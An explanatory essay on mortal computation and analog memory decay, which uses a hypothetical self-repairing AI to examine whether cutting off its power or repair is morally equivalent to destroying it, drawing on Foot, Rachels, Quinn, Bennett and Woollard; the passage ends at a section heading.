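# Killing versus letting die when a self-maintaining AI's hardware decays

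## Computers that die with their hardware, and what letting die means

Mortal computation is computation whose learned content depends on one particular piece of hardware and disappears when that hardware fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term in 2022 for a low-power analog computer that would learn by exploiting the peculiarities of its own circuits. Other researchers have since combined this idea with the older one of a self-maintaining agent, a system that uses energy and materials to repair the parts that keep it going. Unlike an ordinary computer program, a machine that fit both descriptions could end because someone smashed it, or because someone cut off its electricity or stopped repairing it and waited.

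Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar distinction between killing people and letting them die. If a self-maintaining machine had moral status, meaning that it mattered for its own sake and could be wronged, would refusing it power or repair be as hard to justify as destroying it? And would the people who chose how fast its parts wear out be responsible for its end? The discussion below assumes that the machine has moral status and does not argue for that assumption.

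### Weights that fit one device

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another. On a digital computer, the weights are a file, and any compatible machine that loads it will behave exactly as the first one did. If someone keeps the weights, switching the first machine off only pauses the network. Crushing the machine destroys one copy of the weights, but what the network learned is lost only when the last copy is destroyed.

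Hinton's paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) proposed giving up the ability to run the same program on different copies of the hardware. Analog hardware represents numbers by physical magnitudes such as voltages, and no two analog chips are quite alike. Digital engineering uses energy and precision to suppress such differences. Hinton suggested leaving them in and letting the learning process find weights that work with them. In a passage quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he wrote that the resulting values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". On another chip, the same numbers would produce a different and probably useless computation.

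This sort of learning needs a training method that doesn't depend on an accurate model of the hardware. Backpropagation, the standard method, does depend on one, because it calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* that mismatches between analog parts corrupt this calculation. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm learns from forward passes alone, as does its successor in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), so the chip never has to run the calculation backwards. Another method, equilibrium propagation, lets the circuit settle twice, once freely and once with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to the difference in voltage across its own device between the two states. Nobody needs to know the device's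 faults, because they affect both measurements.

Computers that die with their hardware are attractive because they can use less energy. According to Ororbia and Friston's *Mortal Computation* (2023), moving data between a processor and off-chip memory uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic performed on it. A chip that computes inside its memory avoids this transfer. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) says that the savings come only from using the hardware's natural physics, which also introduces the hardware's natural variability.

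The drawback of these computers is that their knowledge is hard to transfer. Hinton's *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* says that an old analog computer can pass on what it knows only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process". Identical digital copies can study thousands of different datasets and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. Although Hinton coined the term for computers that die with their hardware, he doubts their commercial future because he concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge.

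Mortality in this sense also comes in degrees. Many analog chips run a network that engineers first trained in software. Ulmann and colleagues describe how copying such a network onto a chip degrades it, so that someone must retrain or at least fine-tune it there. If the software original survives, only that further training is lost when the chip dies. The loss is greater when the network learned on the device. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, proposes training of this kind, in which the physical array makes each prediction and a controller corrects the weights from the measured error, so that they come to compensate for the array's fixed faults. Someone could still read out and save those weights, but they would be fitted to a chip that no longer exists.

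### How analog memory decays

An analog chip of this kind typically stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device at the crossing of two wires. A voltage on one wire drives a current through the device in proportion to its conductance, and the currents from many devices add up on the other wire. This is how the circuit performs the multiplications and additions that a neural network needs. Any physical change that alters a device's conductance therefore alters a weight. Digital memory tolerates small losses because each cell has only a few well-separated states and error correction protects them, but analog memory lacks this margin.

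One common type, phase-change memory, uses a speck of material that conducts well as a crystal and badly as a glass. A short, strong pulse melts part of the speck, which then freezes as glass. The conductance of the glass slowly falls afterwards, which engineers call drift. The usual model is a power law, G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^−ν, where G is the conductance, t the time since programming, t₀ a reference time and ν the drift coefficient. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, added a thin conducting film that largely sets the conductance when the chip reads the cell. One version of their cell had a median ν of 0.006. By the power law, such a cell would lose about 10 percent of its conductance between one second and one year after programming, compared with more than 80 percent if ν were 0.1.

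Resistive memory, which changes its conductance by other physical means, also drifts. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the average shift grows with the logarithm of time, so the shift after a year is only about one and a half times the shift after a day.

A third type holds its weights as electric charge on an isolated piece of a transistor, the floating gate, and the charge leaks. Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, measured the leakage in real cells for 60 days at room temperature and then simulated its effect on image-recognition networks. One network began at 93.7 percent accuracy. When they only recalibrated it, by re-estimating the average signal levels in each layer from sample images, accuracy was 91.3 percent after 10 days, 86.9 after 30 and 59.6 after 60. When they also adjusted the voltage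 used for reading to compensate for the average loss of charge, accuracy was still 91.4 percent on day 60. Something other than the memory cells has to keep supplying the sample images and the adjusted voltage.

Learning causes a different kind of wear, because each rewrite of a weight strains the device that stores it. Syed and colleagues ran their phase-change cell through a million write pulses, which they report as a hundredfold improvement for that material. For resistive devices, *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives a limit of roughly a million to a billion writes and treats reading as causing practically no wear. A chip can therefore last a long time if it only runs a network it has already learned, but continued learning wears it out. *M2RU* (2025), a design for a chip that learns continuously, projects a life of about 6.9 years if the chip learns every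 millisecond and each device survives a billion writes. If each device survives only a million writes, the bottom of the range, the same calculation gives about two and a half days.

None of this shows that analog memory must decay quickly. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) followed 100 programmed devices on a single chip and found no change in the spread of their conductances after two months. Two months is short, and the conductances could all have shifted together without changing the spread, but the result suggests that the rate of decay depends a good deal on the choice of device. A designer therefore has some control over how long the machine lasts, and might even have reasons to prefer a short life.

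### Machines that would look after themselves

Hinton's mortal computer need not do anything about its own decay. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston use the same term for a computer that maintains itself, modelled on the living cell. Ororbia works on brain-inspired computing, and Friston is the neuroscientist best known for the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms hold themselves together. A cell has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings and lets selected materials through. It takes in energy, without which it would move towards thermodynamic equilibrium and die. It also replaces its damaged parts, including the parts that do the replacing.

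Their informal definition of a mortal computer has five conditions. The computer has a physical form, with a boundary through which it senses and acts, and an internal model of its surroundings. To persist, it must stay in certain states, such as having a charged battery and a safe temperature, and these states direct it towards resources. It regulates them as a body regulates its temperature. Its perception, learning and structural changes all reduce a single quantity, the free energy. Its makers design its hardware and software together.

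In slightly simplified notation, the free energy is F = KL(q(o) ‖ p(o | m)) − log p(m), where m is the state of the machine's boundary, o is the state of the world outside, and q is the estimate of o that the machine's internal state encodes. The first term measures how far q is from the estimate that the boundary's state would justify. The second term grows as the boundary's state becomes less typical of a machine of this kind. A working machine rarely overheats or runs out of battery, so those states are untypical. Because the first term is never negative, F can be low only if the second term is low too, so a machine that keeps F low tends to stay out of untypical states.

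Persistence is a "goal" here only in a rather thin sense. Ororbia and Friston note that, strictly, persistence comes first, and anything that keeps a boundary for long enough can then be described as working to preserve itself. The mathematics would fit even a machine that had no wish to continue, or no wishes at all.

One proposal divides mortal computers into three classes. A homeostatic computer corrects departures from its safe range after they occur. An allostatic one also anticipates them, for example by saving power before a shortage. An autopoietic one can also repair and reproduce itself. The self-maintaining AI considered here belongs in the third class because it repairs itself, though it may not reproduce.

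Ororbia and Friston list five "extant" mortal computers, but the examples are more modest than that label suggests. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's homeostat was an electromechanical device that stepped through switch settings until its variables came back into range. Gordon Pask's electrochemical thread comes closer to a mortal computer. Iron threads grew between electrodes in a dish of acidic solution while current flowed, and a thread that carried no current dissolved again. The other three are living material: small robots made of frog cells, cultured neural tissue and fungi. These do repair themselves, but the ability comes from their biology. Ororbia and Friston say of a fully autopoietic machine only that building one would be "far from trivial".

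The position has not changed much since. In his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia still offers mortal computing as one possible pathway. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) likewise treats mortal computers made of neural tissue as proposed systems, and adds that analog electronic networks might qualify because their parts unavoidably vary. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) describes a network that learns to keep a pole upright without any outside reward, using rules in the spirit of Friston's principle. The work is a computational proof of concept, and the network stabilises the pole rather than its own hardware. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) describes a circuit whose logic gates each follow a learned local rule. After damage, the gates can together restore the circuit's function by changing what each of them computes. This repair adds no new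 parts, and it takes place in digital logic rather than in analog memory that cannot be copied. None of these projects combines learning that depends on one device, an intake of energy and the physical renewal of worn parts in a single artificial machine.

### Must a conscious computation be a mortal one?

Johannes Kleiner, who works on the mathematics of consciousness, defines mortal computation as part of a larger argument. Every digital processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of elementary operations, and a program orders those operations and passes results between them. Kleiner calls a computation immortal if and only if one can compose it in this way from some class of reference computations. A mortal computation is any computation that is not immortal, a definition he describes as purely negative.

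Kleiner then assumes computational functionalism, the view that having an experience consists in carrying out a certain computation. Suppose that pain is such a computation, and that some animal feels pain but cannot be programmed, because its nervous system cannot run any computer's instruction set. Anything that carries out a program must be able to perform the program's elementary operations. The animal cannot perform them, so pain is not a program. Programming languages can express every Turing computation (any computation that the standard mathematical model of a computer can perform), so pain is not a Turing computation either. Since he takes all immortal computations to be Turing computations, pain must be mortal.

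The weak step in the argument is the one about elementary operations. The same program becomes two different lists of instructions when compiled for a phone and for a laptop, so carrying out a computation does not seem to require any one list. A brain and a chip might likewise perform the same computation in different ways.

Kleiner's classes of computation are also a problem. He holds that all immortal computations are Turing computations, that all Turing computations can be programmed, and that all programs are immortal. These claims make the three classes identical, so "mortal" comes to mean "not a Turing computation". Hinton claimed only that weights learned on one chip are no use on another. A Turing machine might still be able to do what such a chip does, if someone measured the chip's quirks, and Ulmann and colleagues report that analog machines which tolerate small disturbances compute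 exactly the same functions as digital ones. Kleiner replies that two different computations can yield the same function, and that his claim is about the computation. He also concedes that an ordinary digital computer might be able to realize a mortal computation, in which case digital machines could be conscious. As it stands, the argument gives little reason to treat a machine's mortality as evidence that it is conscious.

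### The example machine

Nobody has built the kind of machine this moral question is about, so it helps to imagine one with specific properties. Its numbers are assumed rather than measured.

The example machine learned everything it knows on its own analog hardware, and no copy would work elsewhere. Its physical condition, called integrity, starts at 100 and loses 1.0 point a day to wear. When integrity reaches 60, the machine fails permanently and everything it has learned is lost. The machine's keeper is whoever currently supplies its energy and servicing. Self-repair restores 0.8 points a day but needs mains power from the keeper. The keeper restores the other 0.2 by replacing parts the machine cannot make. The machine's own solar panel powers its thinking but is too weak to power self-repair.

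The machine has 40 points to lose, so its remaining life in days is 40 divided by its net daily loss.

| What happens to the machine | Net loss per day | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Someone crushes it | – | Day 0 |
| No mains power, no servicing | 1.0 | Day 40 |
| Mains power only | 0.2 | Day 200 |
| Mains power and servicing | 0 | No fixed end |

Real drift is fastest at the start, and it can often be corrected without replacing anything. The example uses a steady rate to keep the arithmetic simple. The solar panel matters more, because it changes what unplugging does. An ordinary computer stops processing when it is unplugged, but its stored weights stay intact. The example machine isn't paused in this way, because it goes on thinking while the hardware that holds everything it has learned wears away.

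The designer is the person or firm that decided how the machine is built and how fast it wears out. The keeper may be someone else, such as a buyer who takes over the machine on day 100 and had no say in its rate of wear.

### Four ways to stand to a machine's end

The distinction between killing and letting die is an instance of the more general one between doing harm and allowing it. The British philosopher Philippa Foot explained the general distinction in terms of a harmful sequence, the chain of events that leads to the harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she said a person can start such a sequence, sustain it, remove a barrier to it, or fail to stop it. Each of these four has a counterpart for the example machine. Suppose the machine has been getting both mains power and servicing, so that repair exactly cancels wear.

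In the first case, the keeper puts the machine into a crusher. This starts a new sequence of events that is unrelated to wear and ends on day 0.

In the second case, a previous tenant has left a heater running beside the machine. The heat is damaging the machine's memory, but a timer is about to switch the heater off while the machine still works. The keeper turns the timer back up. The sequence would have stopped by itself, but the keeper has kept it going until the machine fails.

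In the third case, the keeper unplugs the machine from the mains and cancels its servicing. This removes the barrier that had been holding off the wear already present in the machine. The machine fails on day 40 from that wear, with no crusher or heater involved.

In the fourth case, a storm trips the circuit breaker the same week the servicing firm goes out of business. The keeper could reset the breaker and hire another firm, but does neither. The machine again fails on day 40, and the keeper has not prevented the failure.

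Foot counts starting or sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and removing a barrier to it or failing to stop it as allowing harm. By her account, the keeper kills the machine in the first two cases and lets it die in the last two. The third case is hard to classify because, as Fiona Woollard objects in building on Foot's account, it does not tell us how to distinguish removing a barrier from sustaining a sequence. One could describe pulling the plug as keeping the wear going when repair would have stopped it, and then it would count as killing.

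The distinction between killing and letting die is often confused with other differences that tend to accompany it, the most familiar being intention. A keeper who backs a van over the machine without seeing it kills it unintentionally, while a keeper who leaves the breaker down because he wants the floor space intends the machine's end but only lets it happen. Certainty is also a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a poisoner kills even if the poison had some chance of failing, while someone who lets a plant die by not watering it makes its death certain if nobody else can reach it.

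The contrast between acting and not acting is harder to separate from the contrast between killing and letting die. Foot kept it separate from her own distinction, observing that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow it to be spoiled. Jonathan Bennett described a benefactor who lets a child starve by telephoning to cancel a regular payment, and a keeper might telephone the electricity company in the same way. Bennett also described a case in which keeping still looks like killing. A man finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates. A keeper who wakes up leaning against the machine's cooling vent and does not move is in much the same position. Not everyone accepts these descriptions. Warren Quinn made action and inaction fundamental to his own account of the distinction, though he allowed exceptions, and he and Foot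 might disagree about a case such as pulling the plug.

The word "killing" covers justified killings as well as wrongful ones. If it meant only wrongful killing, the claim that killing is worse than letting die would be true by definition. People ordinarily speak of killing in self-defence, and letting die can be appalling, as when parents let a child starve. A keeper might be right to smash the example machine to stop a fire from spreading through a hospital, and wrong to leave its breaker down for forty days out of idle curiosity about how it would end. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether killing is still harder to justify than letting die when the motive, burden and outcome are the same.

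## Crushing a machine or leaving it to fail

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels tried to answer this question with something like a controlled experiment. He set out to describe two deaths that differed only in that one person was killed and the other was allowed to die. He retold both cases in a later book chapter, *Active and Passive Euthanasia*.

Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit a fortune if his own young cousin dies, and he creeps into the bathroom planning to drown him. As Jones enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if he needs to, but the boy drowns without his doing anything.

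A similar pair of cases can be built with the example machine. Two keepers, Cole and Webb, each take over a machine on the same day, and each wants its rack for something else. Cole's machine has had full power and servicing, and he puts it in a crusher the next day. Webb has also booked the crusher for the next day, but then he finds that his machine will fail that day anyway. A previous keeper cancelled its servicing 199 days ago, and it has been losing 0.2 points a day since then and now stands at 60.2. A spare part on the shelf would save it, takes five minutes to fit and has no other use. Webb leaves the part on the shelf and keeps his booking in case the machine doesn't fail. It fails the next day, and by that evening both racks are free.

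Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. Both men acted for money and got the same result. Nobody would think better of Jones if he pleaded that he had only stood there and let the boy die. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die is never in itself a reason to judge the killing worse. He called this the Equivalence Thesis. Webb's plea that he never touched the machine sounds just as weak, at least to anyone who accepts that the machine mattered.

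Webb might add that wear, not he, caused the machine's end. Rachels answered the medical version of this defence by arguing that it is bad to cause a death but also bad to let someone die whom one could easily save, so having only let someone die does not show that one did nothing wrong. He added that people object to causing death because they think death a great evil, and that this reason no longer applies when death is no worse for a patient than living on. This second point does not apply to Webb, who had no reason to think his machine would be better off failing.

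The Equivalence Thesis allows killing and letting die to differ in other ways, such as how much suffering they involve. Rachels described hospitals that withheld surgery from newborns with Down's syndrome and a blocked intestine, who took days to die of dehydration and infection when an injection would have been quicker. Babies with the syndrome but no blockage lived, so a child's survival depended on its intestine, even though the parents refused surgery because of the syndrome. A keeper who believed he was allowed to neglect a machine but never to crush it could cause the same two problems. He might leave an unwanted machine to fail over 40 days, which would be cruel if failing were unpleasant, and whether he could get rid of it at all might depend on whether some part happened to break. Rachels admitted that such considerations are not a rigorous argument. One could reply that the hospitals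 should have operated on all the babies.

### Whether the cases are equal

Scott Hill denies that Rachels kept everything else the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill argues that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, but Smith could not merely let his cousin die, because the cousin was in no danger. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him drown. This man seems worse than either Smith or Jones, and Hill thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

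In the machine version, a keeper finds his machine at 60.2, due to fail tomorrow, and crushes it today. If he does it because he enjoys the noise, he seems worse than Webb, but his enjoyment would explain why. If he does it because the scrap dealer's lorry leaves tonight, he still deprives the machine of its last day, which is a difference in outcome. If the machine is due to fail within the minute, that difference is gone too, and it is hard to find anything to hold against the keeper that one would not also hold against Webb. Hill's own case may be persuasive partly because a man who kills a drowning child with his own hands seems to want to do it.

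Hill's observation applies to the machine cases in another way. Smith's cousin was healthy, but every machine in the examples is wearing out and keeps working only because someone supplies power and parts. Anyone who keeps such a machine can get rid of it more slowly by withholding them, and Cole could have cut off both and waited 40 days. Philosophers dispute whether that would have been letting the machine die. If it would have been, Cole had the option that Smith lacked, and he resembles Hill's man more than he resembles Smith.

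Frances Kamm questions whether Smith and Jones are morally on a par. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. Nobody could really bring back what a crushed mortal computer had learned, but we can imagine, as Kamm does with the child, that a workshop could restore either machine at the cost of everything its keeper owned. It seems a little fairer to ruin Cole than to ruin Webb. The contrast is much weaker than in Kamm's example, though, because Webb could have saved the machine in five minutes at no expense. It also concerns what the two keepers owe afterwards, which need not match how badly they behaved. Two equally drunk drivers may owe very different amounts if only one of them hits somebody.

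Kamm explains that killing is usually worse than letting die because a person who is let die loses only life he would have had with the help of the person who let him die. Webb's machine likewise loses only the time that his spare part and later servicing would have given it. Cole's machine would have lasted 40 days without help, and Cole takes those days away, but any time after that would have depended on his power and servicing. Kamm accepts that some killings share the features that make letting die easier to justify, and that these killings are morally equivalent to letting die. Her explanation therefore has the odd result that, as far as dependence on help goes, Cole's act is worse than Webb's only because of the 40 days. If a keeper crushed a machine with no reserve of its own, that would be no worse than what Webb did.

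### What an equal pair can prove

Suppose that Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, and that Cole and Webb are equally bad. Shelly Kagan objects that nothing follows about killing and letting die in general. To generalize, Rachels must assume that if a factor ever matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would be true if we judged an act by adding up separate amounts for its motive, its outcome and so on. Kagan asks why the amounts should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

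Suppose, as a crude rule, that an act is exactly as bad as its worst feature, and give greed 10 points of badness, killing 5 and letting die 2. Cole and Webb both score 10, because greed is the worst feature of both acts. Without the greed, the killing scores 5 and the letting die 2. Nobody believes this rule, but under it killing is worse than letting die even though Rachels's pair comes out equal.

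Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) compares two cases in which greed is not the motive. In both, Bob has a deadly snakebite and must get to hospital. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but he doesn't, because he would then not reach the hospital in time. In the second, the boulder blocks Bob's only road. He pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. Most people think that Bob may refuse to stop the boulder but may not push it. If a machine mattered as much as a person, a keeper with a snakebite would presumably be allowed to drive past one that needed a part, but not to drive over it. If the machine mattered much less than a person, he would perhaps be allowed to do either.

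Warren Quinn's view explains why the greedy pair and the snakebite pair give different results. He thought the distinction governs how strong a reason one needs to justify an act, but does not settle how bad the act is without such a reason. He compared it with the right to privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Similarly, Cole needed a much better reason than Webb did, but wanting an empty rack was not a good enough reason for either. If each had wanted the rack for equipment that would save five other machines, that reason might have justified what Webb did but not what Cole did.

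Quinn's reply seems to answer Rachels's argument most directly. Under the Equivalence Thesis, killing is permissible in given circumstances if and only if letting die is. But neither man in Rachels's bathroom cases does anything permissible, so the two cases cannot show that killing and letting die need equally strong reasons.

Giving up the distinction would also have unwelcome consequences. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, quotes Philippa Foot's remark that people are not inclined to think keeping money from Oxfam to buy a winter coat is as bad as murdering someone for one. If the two were equally bad, either people would be permitted to kill for their own projects or they would have to make constant sacrifices to save strangers. The same choice would arise if many self-maintaining machines existed. Without the distinction, anyone permitted to buy a coat instead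 of a part for a distant machine would also be permitted to crush a machine to get a coat.

Caring less about machines would not remove the need for a distinction between doing and allowing harm. *Utilitarianism for animals* (Woollard, 2021) discusses a similar argument by Alison Hills about wild animals. Suppose zebras matter so little that a person may pursue a career while lions eat hundreds of them alive. Without that distinction, he may also inflict the same pain on hundreds of zebras if his career requires it. This argument will not persuade anyone who already believes that people should give up far more for others than they do.

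### Bennett's count of possible movements

Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between killing and letting die loses its moral importance once it is stated precisely. Imagine a square in which each point represents one exact way a person could move at a certain moment. If only a small part of the square represents movements that lead to a death, and the person makes one of them, Bennett calls his relation to the death positive, which is roughly what people mean by killing. If those movements fill a large part of the square, the relation is negative, which is roughly letting die. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively related to its death, because most of what he could have done would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of a car's path is negatively related to its death.

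This analysis fits the two keepers well. Perhaps one in a thousand of Cole's possible movements would have started the crusher, and one in a thousand of Webb's would have begun fitting the part. But whether 1 or 999 movements in a thousand lead to the machine's end seems morally irrelevant. Bennett thought the moral difference depends on how hard the death was to avoid. A person can usually avoid killing in many easy ways, while a rescue requires something particular and often demanding, so people regard killing as worse. Bennett found no moral difference when the death is equally hard to avoid. Cole has to give up a rack to spare his machine, and Webb has to give up a rack and five minutes.

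Woollard replies that the proportions matter because they determine how much freedom each rule leaves. A rule against crushing the machine leaves Cole free to make 999 of every thousand possible movements, while a rule requiring Webb to fit the part leaves him only one. Being restricted in this way for five minutes is no hardship, but a general requirement to prevent harm could determine how Webb used his hands for the rest of his life.

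Bennett's analysis also misclassifies some cases. In an example from Quinn, dust will settle on an electric circuit if Henry keeps perfectly still, and this will set off an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so by Bennett's count Henry is positively related to the death if he keeps still, though intuitively he only lets Bill die. Quinn also imagined a motion detector that will set off the explosion if Henry moves. Almost every movement then leads to the death, so by Bennett's count Henry is negatively related to it if he waves an arm, though he plainly kills Bill. People's moral judgements seem to follow the ordinary classification. Henry may let the dust settle if he must do so to save five others, but he may not set off the detector to save them.

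Bennett replied that keeping still rarely affects anything, so people wrongly assume it must be a way of allowing something to happen. His example of a man who suffocates someone by staying seated on her chest gives this reply some support. But the reply explains the judgement about the dust better than the judgement about the detector, where it is hard to believe that Henry does not kill Bill.

Frances Howard-Snyder objects to Bennett's count with a case that does not depend on keeping still. An assassin named Sassan shoots Victor dead while another assassin, Baxter, watches. Baxter would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Sassan could have saved Victor by turning his gun on Baxter, but almost anything else he did would have ended in Victor's death. On Bennett's count, Sassan's relation to the death is therefore negative, like that of someone who lets a person die. Bennett suggested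 asking about Victor's death at a particular time, since Baxter's shot might have come later. Howard-Snyder then changed the story so that Baxter would have killed Victor at exactly the same time.

Decay can take Baxter's role. Suppose a machine will fail at noon unless someone makes one quick repair, and its keeper instead starts a crusher that destroys it at exactly noon. Almost anything else he could have done would also have led to the machine failing at noon, so by Bennett's count he is in the same position as Webb. That seems wrong, since the crusher destroyed the machine, not the wear. If Bennett has analysed a distinction other than the one between killing and letting die, its lack of moral significance gives little reason to think that killing is no worse than letting die.

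### Whether the hardware belongs to the machine

These replies leave open why killing should need a stronger justification. Quinn answered that a person's body belongs to that person. He imagined a morality that let people injure or kill a man whenever others stood to gain more than he would lose. The man would have no real say over his own body, which would in effect belong to the community. To have a say, he must sometimes be able to refuse even when others have the greater need.

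Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not explained why this protection should follow the line between doing and allowing harm, when one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard tries to explain this by asking what it means for a body to belong to someone. If Bob's body belongs to him, other people may not damage it without his consent, though they need not hold an umbrella over him when it rains. He also does not have to let them use his body whenever they could make better use of it. A rule against doing harm protects him from other people's actions. He also needs a permission to allow harm, because if the rule against allowing harm were as strict as the rule against doing it, he would have to use his body to protect everyone else's.

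The machine's hardware presumably legally belongs to its keeper or to a firm that leases it out. If legal ownership settled what morally belongs to whom, Cole would have damaged nothing that belonged to the machine, and the rule against doing harm, as Woollard explains it, would not protect the machine.

In Woollard's sense, a thing can belong to someone who does not legally own it. A car that Bob has borrowed or rented belongs to him while he has the use of it, although he may not sell it. A living person's body belongs to that person whatever relation anyone else has to it. Even when laws treated human beings as property, their bodies were still their own. If the machine were a person, its hardware would likewise belong to it, even if someone had bought the machine.

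According to Woollard, a person's body is special because the person acts on the world through it, the world acts on the person through it, and its condition largely determines how well the person's life is going. The example machine could meet all three conditions if it had some means of acting. An ordinary program has a weaker claim to any particular computer because it can easily move to another. A machine whose learning works on only one device is tied to that device much as a person is tied to a body.

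The ability to repair itself would not be enough to make a machine's body belong to it in a way that rules out harming it. Woollard considers a single-celled organism that moves about and has better or worse chances of survival, but has no experiences. In her view, its body does not belong to it in this way, because its actions and interests have no moral significance of their own. A self-repairing machine without experiences would be in the same position, unless its actions and interests mattered morally for some other reason. Woollard also imagines a hive mind, in which each separate body is related to the whole as a thumb is to a person. A fleet of digital copies that constantly pooled their learning might be similar. Machines that could not share their weights would more likely be separate individuals.

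Even if the hardware did not belong to the machine, crushing it could be harder to justify than neglecting it. Woollard gives the example of a rare tree, to which nothing belongs. A person may let the tree burn to avoid some sacrifice, because his body and resources are his own, but he may not burn it to avoid the same sacrifice. He may, though, destroy one rare tree to save several others. She treats sentient animals that are not persons similarly, but suggests that some, such as cows, also have a weak claim to their own bodies. Killing one cow to save another with a prettier coat would wrong the first cow, although it might be permissible to infect a few giraffes with a disease to make a vaccine for a large population.

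| The machine's moral position | Is it harder to justify crushing it than leaving it to fail, to spare the keeper a cost? | May someone crush one machine to save others? |
|---|---|---|
| It can suffer harm, but its hardware does not belong to it | Yes | Yes, even to save two |
| Its hardware belongs to it, as weakly as a cow's body belongs to her | Yes | Perhaps, to save many |
| It is a person, and its hardware fully belongs to it | Yes | Not to save two |

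The "yes" is less secure for a machine with no claim to its hardware than for a tree. Woollard's reasoning assumes that leaving the tree alone doesn't require the use of anything that belongs to the agent. Leaving Cole's machine alone means leaving it in his rack, so a rule against crushing it would require him to let the machine use something of his. If he could give the machine away, sparing it would require little of him and the comparison with the tree would hold again.

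Moral status could also form a hierarchy. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a view on which rules against sacrificing one individual for others apply at every level, but individuals at lower levels may be sacrificed for those above them. On this view, a machine that ranked below people might have no protection when a person's life was at stake, but some protection from a keeper who wanted to sacrifice it to save two other machines. Woollard's weak claim would be easier to override, even among equals.

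### Respect for persons

Jeff McMahan suggests in *The Ethics of Killing* that the distinction between killing and letting die "derives its significance from the requirement of respect for persons" (quoted in Persson and Savulescu 2005, *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*). Persons in this sense have higher mental abilities such as self-consciousness, so on this view the distinction would not matter for the many possible machines that lack them. McMahan is discussing abortions that remove a foetus whole, so that it dies because it cannot survive outside the womb. He thinks that these can be cases of letting die, but that they are morally no different from abortions that kill the foetus directly, because foetuses are not persons.

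A machine that could suffer but was not aware of itself would be in the same position. Its end might matter a good deal, but crushing it would be no harder to justify than withholding the part. If saving five other machines that needed the rack justified Webb in leaving the part on the shelf, it would also justify Cole in using the crusher.

Persson and Savulescu object that newborns are not persons in this sense either, yet common-sense morality holds that killing a newborn is worse than letting one die. Being a person therefore seems unnecessary for the distinction to matter. It also seems insufficient, because people do not ordinarily think killing oneself is morally worse than letting oneself die.

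McMahan could answer the point about one's own death by appealing to consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in discussing Quinn, a right against harm gives a person a say over his body only if he can waive it. Someone who chooses to end his own life has waived that right, so respect for him gives no reason to prefer letting die to killing.

Newborns are a harder problem, though McMahan could reply that common sense is mistaken about them. Persson and Savulescu could hardly insist that common sense is right, since they deny that the distinction matters morally at all. But their objection still works against anyone who defends the distinction with common-sense judgements about adults and then sets aside similar judgements about newborns.

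Woollard's approach can more easily include newborns, because a baby can feel, and what happens to its body can be good or bad for it, before it is self-aware. She is inclined to include all human children among those whom the full rule protects, though she does not defend that here. The same reasoning would give a sentient machine without self-awareness some protection, though perhaps no more than a cow has. Cole could not then excuse himself merely by showing that the machine was not self-aware.

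## Unplugging the charger

Cole used a crusher, but he could have emptied his rack by pulling out a plug and waiting. Suppose another keeper unplugs the mains supply and leaves the servicing contract running. The machine can no longer repair itself, and servicing restores only 0.2 of the 1.0 points it loses each day, so it fails on day 50.

This keeper resembles Cole because he acted, and the machine would have kept working if he hadn't. He also resembles Webb because the wear that ruined the machine had begun before he unplugged the charger, and the electricity had only been holding it back.

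Two tests for telling killing from letting die give opposite answers here. The first is whether the victim would still have died if the agent had never existed. If nobody else would have supplied the machine with power, it would have failed without this keeper, so by this test he let it die. The second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Donagan, is based on what would have happened if the agent had been asleep or in a trance at the time. A sleeping keeper would have left the charger plugged in, so by this test the keeper killed the machine.

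Neither test is reliable in general. Shelly Kagan's counterexample to the first is a king who refuses food to a younger brother who has squandered his inheritance. The brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well if the king had never been born, so by this test the king kills him, but the king only lets him starve. Jonathan Bennett's counterexample to the second is a man who suppresses a muscular spasm that would have made him hit an alarm button. By this test, which is Donagan's, the man keeps the alarm silent, though he seems only to refrain from setting it off.

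### Three questions about the aid

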